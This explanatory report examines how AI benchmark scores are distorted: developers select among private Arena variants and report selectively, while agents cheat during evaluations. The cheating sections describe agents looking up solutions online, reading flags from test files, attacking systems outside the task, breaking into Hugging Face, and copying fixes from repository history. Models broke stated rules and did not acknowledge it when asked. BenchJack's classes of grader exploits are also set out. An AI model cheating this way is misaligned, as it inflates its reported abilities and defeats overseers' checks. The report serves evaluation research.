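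Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before the release. The study used data from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta, and they acknowledge that Cohere had submitted its own models. They could not see the 27 variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows how much selection raised Maverick's score.

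Statistics can show how much selection alone would be worth. Suppose all 27 variants were equally good and each score had an independent, normally distributed error. Then

expected best score = true score + m × standard error

where m is the average value of the largest of 27 draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 2.0, so the best score lies about two standard errors above the true value even though no variant is better than the others.

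On the Arena's rating scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Against opponents of equal strength, a rating from v votes has a standard error of about 347/√v points if ties are ignored. The following table uses this approximation.

| Equally good variants tested | m | Expected gain with 1,000 votes each | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each |
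|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A gain of 22 points raises a model's share of votes against the same opponent from 50% to 53%. A user would hardly notice the difference, but it can move the model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment in which Cohere entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between.

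Real variants also differ in ability. Suppose their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the error from 1,000 votes. The best-scoring of 27 variants would then score about 31 points above the average variant, and half of that lead would reflect greater ability. Releasing that variant would give users a better model than choosing one at random, but its published score would still be about 16 points too high.

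### The Arena's reply and its new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of the criticism. It correctly notes that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer that can discard the lower score can still use that noise to raise its reported score.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one summary, but about 50 from twenty in the main text. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena objects that the spread of scores in them is arbitrary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. A gain of 50 points from twenty variants requires a spread of about 27 points, more than twice the error from 1,000 votes.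 A gain that large is therefore plausible only if the variants receive few votes or differ considerably in quality, in which case much of the gain reflects a better model.

LMArena said it published a score only for the model a developer released, a policy meant to stop developers from reporting their highest test score. Willison found this response disappointing because it skipped over the paper's point that if the developer releases whichever variant scored best, the published score is still the highest of many.

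Votes cast after the release are a better remedy, because they play no part in the selection. If the winner gained 22 undeserved points from its first 1,000 votes and the Arena pools those with 2,000 new ones, the excess falls to about 7 points. If the Arena discards the old votes, the excess disappears. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

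The leaderboard is now called Arena. Under its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. A developer that wants a score published at an early launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. This rule addresses the Maverick problem. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw any they don't like. Arena has not adopted the main recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer may test at once, for example to three.

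Access to private testing was also disputed. LMArena said that a policy it published in March 2024 let all providers test as many variants as its capacity allowed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private variants from academic laboratories between January and March 2025 and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena's promise to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants suggests that the earlier policy was unclear.

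Private variants also give their developers data, because each one receives questions from real users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. LMArena said the study undercounted open models at 8.8% and put their share at 40.9%. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, since the study counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding them to the models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%.

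Arena prompts are useful for training because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested each on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, where an AI judge compared each version's answers with those of a Llama model. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%.

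LMArena objects that the experiment used a fixed test with an AI judge rather than the live leaderboard, so it can't show how many places a model would gain there from the data. It does show that Arena data helps a model answer Arena questions. The gain did not extend to general knowledge, as MMLU scores fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, in the version with the most Arena data.

### Choosing what to report

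A developer can also publish only the scores that favor its model. Suppose two equally able models take 20 benchmarks, and the difference between their scores on each has a standard error of 2.8 points. Each model will lead on about ten. If one developer publishes only its five best comparisons, its model will appear to lead by 3.4 points on average, even though every published score is accurate.

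Developers can also raise a score through their choice of test settings. Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers that Llama 4 phrased as "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, the smaller model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on its index and Maverick rose from 49 to 50. A developer that makes such allowances for its own model but copies its rivals' scores from elsewhere can report a lead that comes only from formatting. It can also create a lead by giving its own model more attempts or more computing time.

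The choice of rivals matters too, and sometimes the test itself gives a new model an advantage over them. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed, so any new model looks better next to those five than it should. In the extreme case, two models that each solve half of all possible questions would score 100% and 0% if the test contained only questions that the first solves and the second doesn't.

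The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Choosing a model for each test can make one system appear to have strengths that are spread across several. LeCun also said that he had had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand. In April 2025, Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets, which is a different accusation.

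Readers can compare a developer's list of benchmarks with the one it published for its previous model and ask why any are missing. An outside organisation can run all the models on the full list with the same settings. The total distortion from selective reporting is hard to estimate, because the best evidence would be the scores that developers didn't publish.

### When optimisation is legitimate

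Developers can legitimately use a good benchmark to decide what to improve in their models. A company that trains its model on thousands of debugging tasks because customers want help with debugging will probably raise both the model's SWE-bench score and its usefulness. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a suspicion that some developers choose training examples to resemble SWE-bench closely, and says this has effects similar to memorisation. Such training is gaming if the model doesn't also get better at fixing bugs unlike those in the benchmark.

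The Arena's operators defended private testing in a similar way, writing on X that if it helps developers satisfy the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing" (quoted in The Decoder). They have a point, since a chatbot is partly meant to please its users. But users may vote for a longer, friendlier answer without checking whether it is correct. Maverick fell from second to fifth when the Arena adjusted for length and formatting, so some of its popularity seems to have come from style. That style might still be useful in a companion app, but not in software that summarises contracts.

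A developer's intent is a poor guide to how much a score overstates ability. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's training data, even though the Olmo team had filtered its data. The team has since fixed the error. An accident on that scale could distort a score more than a deliberate attempt to tune a model to voters' tastes. Gains that also appear on new test items and related tests are much better evidence of real improvement than the developer's good intentions.

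### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to keep the test items secret. This prevents contamination while the items stay secret, but outsiders can't check them for errors, and there can be many. A review of FrontierMath found fatal errors in 42% of the problems. Wohnig and colleagues add that a private benchmark gives its owner sole control over who may take the test and how it is scored. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the organiser has to send the questions there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that developers who host their own models can collect every prompt the Arena sends them.

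Another defence is to keep writing new items and to record when each one appeared. A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. LiveBench, for example, regularly replaces questions and publishes the old ones so others can check them. But somebody has to pay for new questions indefinitely, and a score from March is comparable with one from September only if both sets are equally difficult. New items can also resemble old ones so closely that training on imitations of the old ones raises the score.

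Advance registration can stop a developer from submitting 27 variants and publishing only the best score, which secret or fresh test items cannot do. The developer names the exact model and settings before the test, and the organiser publishes every result. Readers who know there were 27 attempts can then discount the best score. Arena already applies part of this rule to public models. Once a test has begun, nobody can stop it, and the score appears at the end. Extending the rule to unreleased models would discourage some useful experiments, because developers would have to publish their failures and might reveal their plans to competitors.

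Registration works poorly on a public benchmark because a developer can run hundreds of variants on its own computers and register only the best one, so it has to be combined with secret or new questions. Wohnig and colleagues propose combining them in PeerBench, a prototype modelled on supervised exams. Models would take unpublished tests in a sealed environment, and the organisers would retire some questions after each round. Before a test, the test writers would publish a hash of the questions and answers, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so others could later check for tampering. PeerBench would need a steady supply of good questions, people to review them, and developers willing to run their most valuable models on somebody else's computers.

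## How far does cheating by AI systems inflate their scores?

An AI system can raise its own score during a test without help from its developer. Agents, which are models that can run commands, edit files and often search the web, sometimes look up an answer or interfere with the scoring instead of doing the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls this cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines it as an action that is outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules and that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

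The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also defines cheating without reference to the model's intentions. CAISI's *Background* counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the instructions forbade it. This definition suits a question about scores, because a copied answer reveals equally little about ability in either case.

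Reports of cheating can refer to attempts, to attempts that earn a pass, or to undeserved passes that remain in a published score. Suppose a model takes 1,000 tests and tries to cheat in 100 of them. Thirty of those attempts earn a pass, and the evaluator catches and cancels 25 of these passes. The remaining five raise the published score by at most half a percentage point, even though the model tried to cheat in 10% of the tests.

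### Attempts in AISI's tests

AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string called a flag. Another language model searched the full record of each run for cheating. All five models tried to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may have missed some cases.

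Common methods of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the test software for the answer. In one case, a setup mistake by AISI made a task impossible to solve. The model persisted, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. After investigating, METR concluded the following month that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key. An evaluator can cancel a score after such an attack but can't undo the break-in.

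AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter more. But it compared only five models, so it was unlikely to detect a moderate trend. Other evidence is mixed. CAISI cites an experiment that used coding tasks deliberately made impossible, so that models could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. A larger study of cybersecurity tasks, described below, found no systematic relationship.

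Asking the models about their behaviour didn't reliably reveal cheating. Their answers didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also of limited use, since it often didn't mention the cheating. In other cases the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model took the action anyway.

AISI's staff read the records behind its published capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. Published scores can therefore be nearly accurate despite these rates of attempted cheating, as long as reviewers catch almost all of it. AISI warns that catching it may become harder as models get better at hiding what they do.

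### Twenty-two models with a search tool

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a benchmark built from past hacking competitions. Competitors often publish their solutions to such tasks, and the agents in the study could search the web, so answers were easy to find.

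Each model attempted every task once under each of three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. The first set had no rule against cheating. The second told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to look up the solution, and the third listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A language model checked every record for cheating, a program searched for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues then excluded 23 Grok 4.20 runs, most of which ended almost immediately.

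Without a rule against cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 runs, or 41.5%. Of those 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating. The share of runs that the models passed without it is

honest solve rate = pass rate × (1 − share of passes with cheating)

which comes to 41.5% × (1 − 0.371) = 26.1%. All but one of the models tried to cheat at least once. They did so in 167 runs, or 33.0%, and still failed in 89 of those.

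The 15-point difference between the two rates is a poor estimate of how much cheating inflated the scores, because it counts every task that a model cheated on and passed as one it could not have solved honestly. Some models may have searched for the answer simply because it was quicker. When the instructions forbade cheating, the honest solve rate rose to 36.0% with the short rule and 34.4% with the long warning. The original pass rate was only about 6 or 7 points higher than those rates.

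For some models the correction is much larger. The table counts passes out of 23 tasks.

| Model | All passes, no rule | Honest passes, no rule | Honest passes, short rule | Honest passes, long warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
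| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

GPT-5.4's score of ten was a fair estimate of its ability, because it solved nine tasks honestly when told not to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues describe the score as inflated fivefold because only two of the ten passes were honest. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks honestly under the short rule, one more than it had passed with cheating. Each model had only one attempt per task, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that luck alone can change a result by about four tasks, so small differences in the table mean little.

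Some of the passes classed as honest may still not reflect skill at hacking. The tasks come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, so a model may have seen published solutions in training and not needed to search for them. The audit could not detect that, and it may also have missed some cheating during the runs. Kouremetis and colleagues did not test their language-model judge separately before the study, though they added the other checks after noticing that the judge missed cheating in long records.

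Nobody had told the models not to search when they made attempts in 33.0% of runs, so that rate doesn't measure their willingness to break rules. The other two conditions are better evidence. Attempts fell to 18.6% of runs with the short rule and 8.5% with the long warning, and passes with cheating fell from 78 to 30 and then 11. Eight models cheated and passed despite the long warning. In seven runs, a model mentioned the rule and then broke it.

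The warning cut the number of runs with web searches from 161 to 25, but the number that tried to find the flag in the test's own files rose from 15 to 20. Evaluators who use only instructions to prevent cheating therefore still have to check the records.

Developers may not have checked their published scores for cheating. Four of the seven developers in the study report cybersecurity evaluations, and Kouremetis and colleagues found no sign that any of the four had audited those results for cheating. Anthropic, for example, had called Cybench saturated after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of its tasks. In Dreadnode's runs, that model never solved more than 17 of the 23 tasks honestly. Dreadnode limited its runs to 30 minutes and one attempt, however, so the lower result doesn't prove that cheating inflated Anthropic's figure. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic excluded trials with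 cheating from its software engineering scores but not from its cybersecurity scores.

### Why NIST's estimate was only 0.3%

In late 2025, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reported that cheating had produced a successful solution in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. Dreadnode's figure for the same benchmark, 37.1%, is more than a hundred times as high, partly because it is a share of passes, while CAISI's is a share of all logs, including failures. As a share of all logs, Dreadnode's rate would be 78 out of 506, or 15.4%.

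That is still about fifty times CAISI's rate, and the choice of models explains much of the remaining gap. CAISI searched old logs collected for other purposes, many of them from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It confirmed only four cases in which a model solved a Cybench task with an answer from the internet. Three involved GPT-5 and one involved o3, both among the newest models in the logs. Older and weaker models added no cases, but their runs still counted in the total, which lowered the rate.

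CAISI also required stronger evidence than Dreadnode. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, several language models reviewed each record and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and people then checked every reported success. CAISI counted a case only if cheating had led to the solution, whereas Dreadnode counted any pass in which the model had searched for the competition or its published solutions, even if the search found nothing useful. An audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, cited by Kouremetis and colleagues, found an intermediate cheating rate of 3.4% (16 of 464 successful Cybench runs).

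Dreadnode's agents also had a dedicated web search tool, while CAISI's had to reach the internet through general programming tools. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' default instructions may also have discouraged cheating, but this cannot explain CAISI's low figure. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that its Cybench instructions at the time did not forbid looking up flags or solutions.

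Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones in CAISI's logs. Every model tried at least once to guess a flag from clues in the task description, and some did so on most of their task attempts, but none guessed correctly. Counting failed attempts would have made the cheating look far worse, even though these guesses didn't affect any score.

CAISI also found cheating on its private version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. In 4.8% of the logs, the model instead passed by crashing the server with a crude method such as flooding it with data. Several models found the same loopholes, which were concentrated in a few tasks.

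On SWE-bench Verified, the average rates across models were 0.1% for looking up newer versions of the code and 0.2% for writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. All five cases of the latter came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so they raised its score by about one percentage point and didn't affect the other models' scores.

### Benchmarks that a cheating agent could beat

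A benchmark may contain loopholes that no model has used yet. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool for finding them in advance. It directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's software, list its weaknesses, and write a program that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program may use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

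Wang and colleagues sort the weaknesses into eight classes. In three, the agent and the grader are not properly separated, because they share a workspace, the grader runs code that the agent supplied, or the grader relies on results that the agent can alter. In two more, the agent can access the reference answer or has more permissions than the task requires. The last three are marking faults, in which text in an answer can sway a language model acting as judge, a loose comparison accepts wrong answers, or the scoring checks something easier than the task itself.

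BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It wrote working exploits for all ten and got near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A few flaws that affected every task were enough to produce the near-perfect scores, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how easily an agent could cheat.

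These results do not show that existing scores on the nine benchmarks are false. BenchJack's agent was told to look for exploits and had access to as much of the benchmark's code as it needed, while a model under test is normally told to solve the task. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack could pass nearly all the tasks by cheating, but CAISI found successful cheating in only about 0.3% of its logs. Those logs came from 2025 models, and newer ones may cheat more often or more successfully. Still, BenchJack shows that a near-perfect score on an unprotected benchmark needs support from the records of the runs.

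Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The first repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, it found new ways around most of the repairs. The share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues then repeated the cycle on those four. After three rounds, the share was below 10% on all of them and zero on WebArena, which tests web browsing, and OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

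SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first repair because their designs let the agent influence the environment that produces its test results. Small changes to the code cannot fix that. Even a rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, powered both the attacks and the repairs, so a different attacker might find exploits that it missed.

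### Answers left in the test environment

Some models can cheat simply by copying an answer that the test environment already contains. Software projects keep a history of every change, and in some versions of SWE-bench this history included the later fix for the problem the model had to solve. Wang and colleagues, citing a report on IQuest-Coder-V1's own code page, say that the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from this history. Its developer had claimed a score of 81.4%.

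The model's score without cheating lies between about 61%, if it could have solved none of those problems by itself, and 81.4%, if it could have solved them all. Finding the exact figure requires another run without the history. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the makers of DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, found that Claude Opus models had used project histories in 18–25% of their passes on SWE-bench Pro, so the problem isn't limited to small developers.

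Removing the history may not be enough. Poolside, which develops coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that its own agent had been taking reference solutions from that history. After fixing the leak, the company found several deeper layers of shortcuts, some of which it says no repair to the benchmark could prevent. It also found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

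The harness can also leak answers, as Yang and colleagues confirmed in four leaderboard configurations. CAISI once discovered a solution accidentally left in a Cybench configuration file, where agents had found it. When a harness gives a model the answer, the score is just as misleading as if the model had searched for it, but the fault lies with whoever built the harness, and it counts as gaming if a developer did it on purpose.

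Under Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, a run now scores zero if the model exploits a loophole, such as finding a solution online. If a submission involves what the organisers call cheating, they remove it from the leaderboard and decide whether the organisation behind it may submit again. Every passing run must also come with a full record so that outsiders can check it.

AI systems can find answers just as easily on the open web. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 494 successful runs by GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 on Frontier Science, whose problems come from published papers. They judged 331 of the passes (67%) misleading, mostly because the model had found the source paper and copied its solution. The two models passed 51% of their 960 runs, but only 17% if the misleading passes are counted as failures. As with Cybench, the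 lower figure probably understates their ability, because they might have solved some of the problems without the paper.

A person checked 53 of these runs by hand. The automatic audit had caught 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine ones, so the 67% figure may be too low. Whether copying from the paper is cheating depends on what the score is meant to show. Finding the right paper is a useful skill for a research assistant, but it is different from deriving a result that nobody has published.

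Shao and colleagues ask separately whether a shortcut existed, whether the system used it, and whether the system received undeserved credit. An agent may open a file containing the answers but never use them, in which case its score is still valid. An agent can also receive undeserved credit without cheating, as happened on WildClawBench, another benchmark for agents, where a faulty grader gave full marks to an empty submission.

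### How to score a run that involved cheating

Evaluators who find cheating must decide what to do with the affected runs. That decision determined almost the entire result when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness.

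METR normally counts a run in which the model cheats as a failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers "a robust measurement", according to R&D World.

The same three choices apply to Dreadnode's 506 runs that had no rule against cheating. Discarding every run with a cheating attempt leaves 339 runs, of which 132 passed.

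| Treatment of runs with cheating | Average pass rate on Cybench | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 26.1% | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 38.9% | 71 hours |
| Count passes as successes | 41.5% | over 270 hours |

A simple equation shows what the choice assumes:

honest score = honest passes + q × passes with cheating

Here q is the share of cheated passes that the system would have achieved without cheating. Counting all cheated passes as failures sets q to 0, and counting them all as successes sets it to 1. Dreadnode's later runs suggest a value of roughly 0.5 to 0.65, if the whole improvement came from tasks that the models had previously passed by cheating. That estimate applies only to those models and tasks. A model that cheats because it is stuck would have a q close to 0.

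Discarding the runs assumes that the system would do as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the rest. If it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, discarding those runs makes the test easier. This may be why the 38.9% figure is slightly higher than the honest solve rates of 34.4% and 36.0% that the models achieved when told not to cheat.

Discarding runs also loses information, and in METR's case it removed the data for several of its few long tasks. The 95% interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or less than two working days to more than five working years. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, even the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress.

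The lowest figure still gives a useful lower limit. Unless METR missed a good deal of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol probably has a horizon of at least about 11 hours, comparable with METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. But the result gives no credible upper limit, so it is much less useful for judging whether the model is below a safety threshold. A better estimate would require new runs in which the model could not cheat or did not try to.

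### The effect of test design

Cheating varies at least as much between tests as between models. In earlier work cited by Kouremetis and colleagues, METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on one set of general tasks and over 30% on a set of research engineering tasks. Shao and colleagues found misleading results in 67% of the passes they examined on Frontier Science, but in none of the 139 runs on MLS-Bench Lite, a machine-learning benchmark. Their figures for some other benchmarks, including 21.7% for SWE-bench Verified, come from runs already flagged as suspicious, so they aren't estimates of how often cheating occurs there.

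Careful design can keep the effect very small even with the newest models. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, with eight runs of each. Before accepting a task, they told agents to get a high score without doing the work, and in some trials showed them the grader's code. During the real test, agents could search only a stored copy of the web. A separate, offline grader then scored their work on cases the agents had never seen.

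Cole and colleagues audited all 2,912 runs and gave zero to any run in which deliberate cheating had affected the graded work. This changed the scores of eight runs but no model's rank. Even if all eight had belonged to one model and each had received full marks, that model's average would have been less than four points too high. The audit may have missed some cheating, but the agents had far fewer opportunities to cheat than in Dreadnode's test.

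Restricting internet access to prevent cheating also limits agents that use it legitimately. In CAISI's logs, these agents most often went online to install software, and on cybersecurity tasks they also consulted manuals and a public database of factored numbers that is useful in code-breaking. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but on cybersecurity tests it still lets agents install software and visit approved sites, since cutting them off completely could make them look less capable than they would be in practice.

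## Does a low score show that a capability is missing?

When a system fails a task, that shows only that it didn't do the task with the prompt, tools and budget it had at the time. A system has a capability if it can succeed in at least one competent setup, so a single success is enough to prove it, provided the system didn't cheat or get lucky. Proving that the capability is missing would require showing that the system fails in every competent setup, and no evaluator can try them all.

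A failure still counts as evidence, and how much depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Let e be the probability that a test gets a pass out of a system that has the ability, and suppose that a system without it always fails. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system has the ability after it fails is

P(capable | failure) = (1 − e) / (2 − e)

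This comes to 33% if e is 0.5, 9% if e is 0.9 and 1% if e is 0.99. Repeating the test helps only if the repeats could fail for different reasons. If the harness lacks a necessary tool, a hundred failures provide no more evidence of a missing capability than one does.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) applies the same reasoning. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the exercise, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

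### Weak prompts and refusals

Sometimes a model fails only because of how the evaluator worded the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested language models on paraphrases of the same questions, and models that got the original wording wrong often got at least one paraphrase right. Some of those successes may be luck, since a model that guesses independently on ten paraphrases of a four-option question has a 94% chance of getting at least one right. The study also counted how often a model was right on every paraphrase, and it concludes that ordinary scores often overstate the knowledge a model can reliably produce. A score can therefore understate what a model can do even when it overstates what the model will do every time.

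An agent's setup can affect its performance more than the choice of model does. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 METR result in which differences in elicitation changed performance on some agentic tasks much more than switching model versions did.

Refusals also lower scores, especially on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic therefore tested a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5 on running online influence campaigns, and it was still well below the level needed to run one autonomously. The released model refused, and its refusals alone would not have shown whether it was unable or unwilling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes testing the company's newest model on hacking benchmarks without the safeguards it adds in production. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

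Defective items lower scores as well, as the audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath showed.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

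ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to decide what to write down in its visible notes for later turns. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and when a conversation gets too long, it uses compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary.

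| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures compare the best run with each harness. When both harnesses use the same effort setting, the gap between them ranges from 36 points at max effort to 80 points at low effort. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at $18,817 for the 99.9% score against $26,098 for the 62.7% score.

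OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had offered an explanation in July. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens (word fragments). OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed an even larger effect.

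ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like one because every developer's model gets the same interface. The Provider Adapter score measures how well Astra plays with the memory features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

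The same interface doesn't suit every model equally, though. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning between steps, so a harness that discards it may handicap them more than it handicaps a rival trained differently. The 62.7% score isn't evidence that Astra couldn't solve the rest of the games, and the higher score is the better measure of what it can do when competently set up.

A harness can also add ability that the model lacks. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a route-finding program, then others to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter. Still, Astra wrote those programs itself, which is better evidence of its ability than if an engineer had supplied a maze solver.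 In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the software vendor Strands Agents claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to 99.95%. How much of that gain reflects Opus 5's own ability depends on what the harness contained.

### Scores as a function of the compute budget

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task to limit cost. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

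AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The number of tokens doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds an average of 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, another 50 million tokens would raise the rate by only about five points, to 35%. Even so, an average run at the 50-million limit cost only about $10, which many attackers could afford. Evaluators pay much more because they need to run many tasks several times each.

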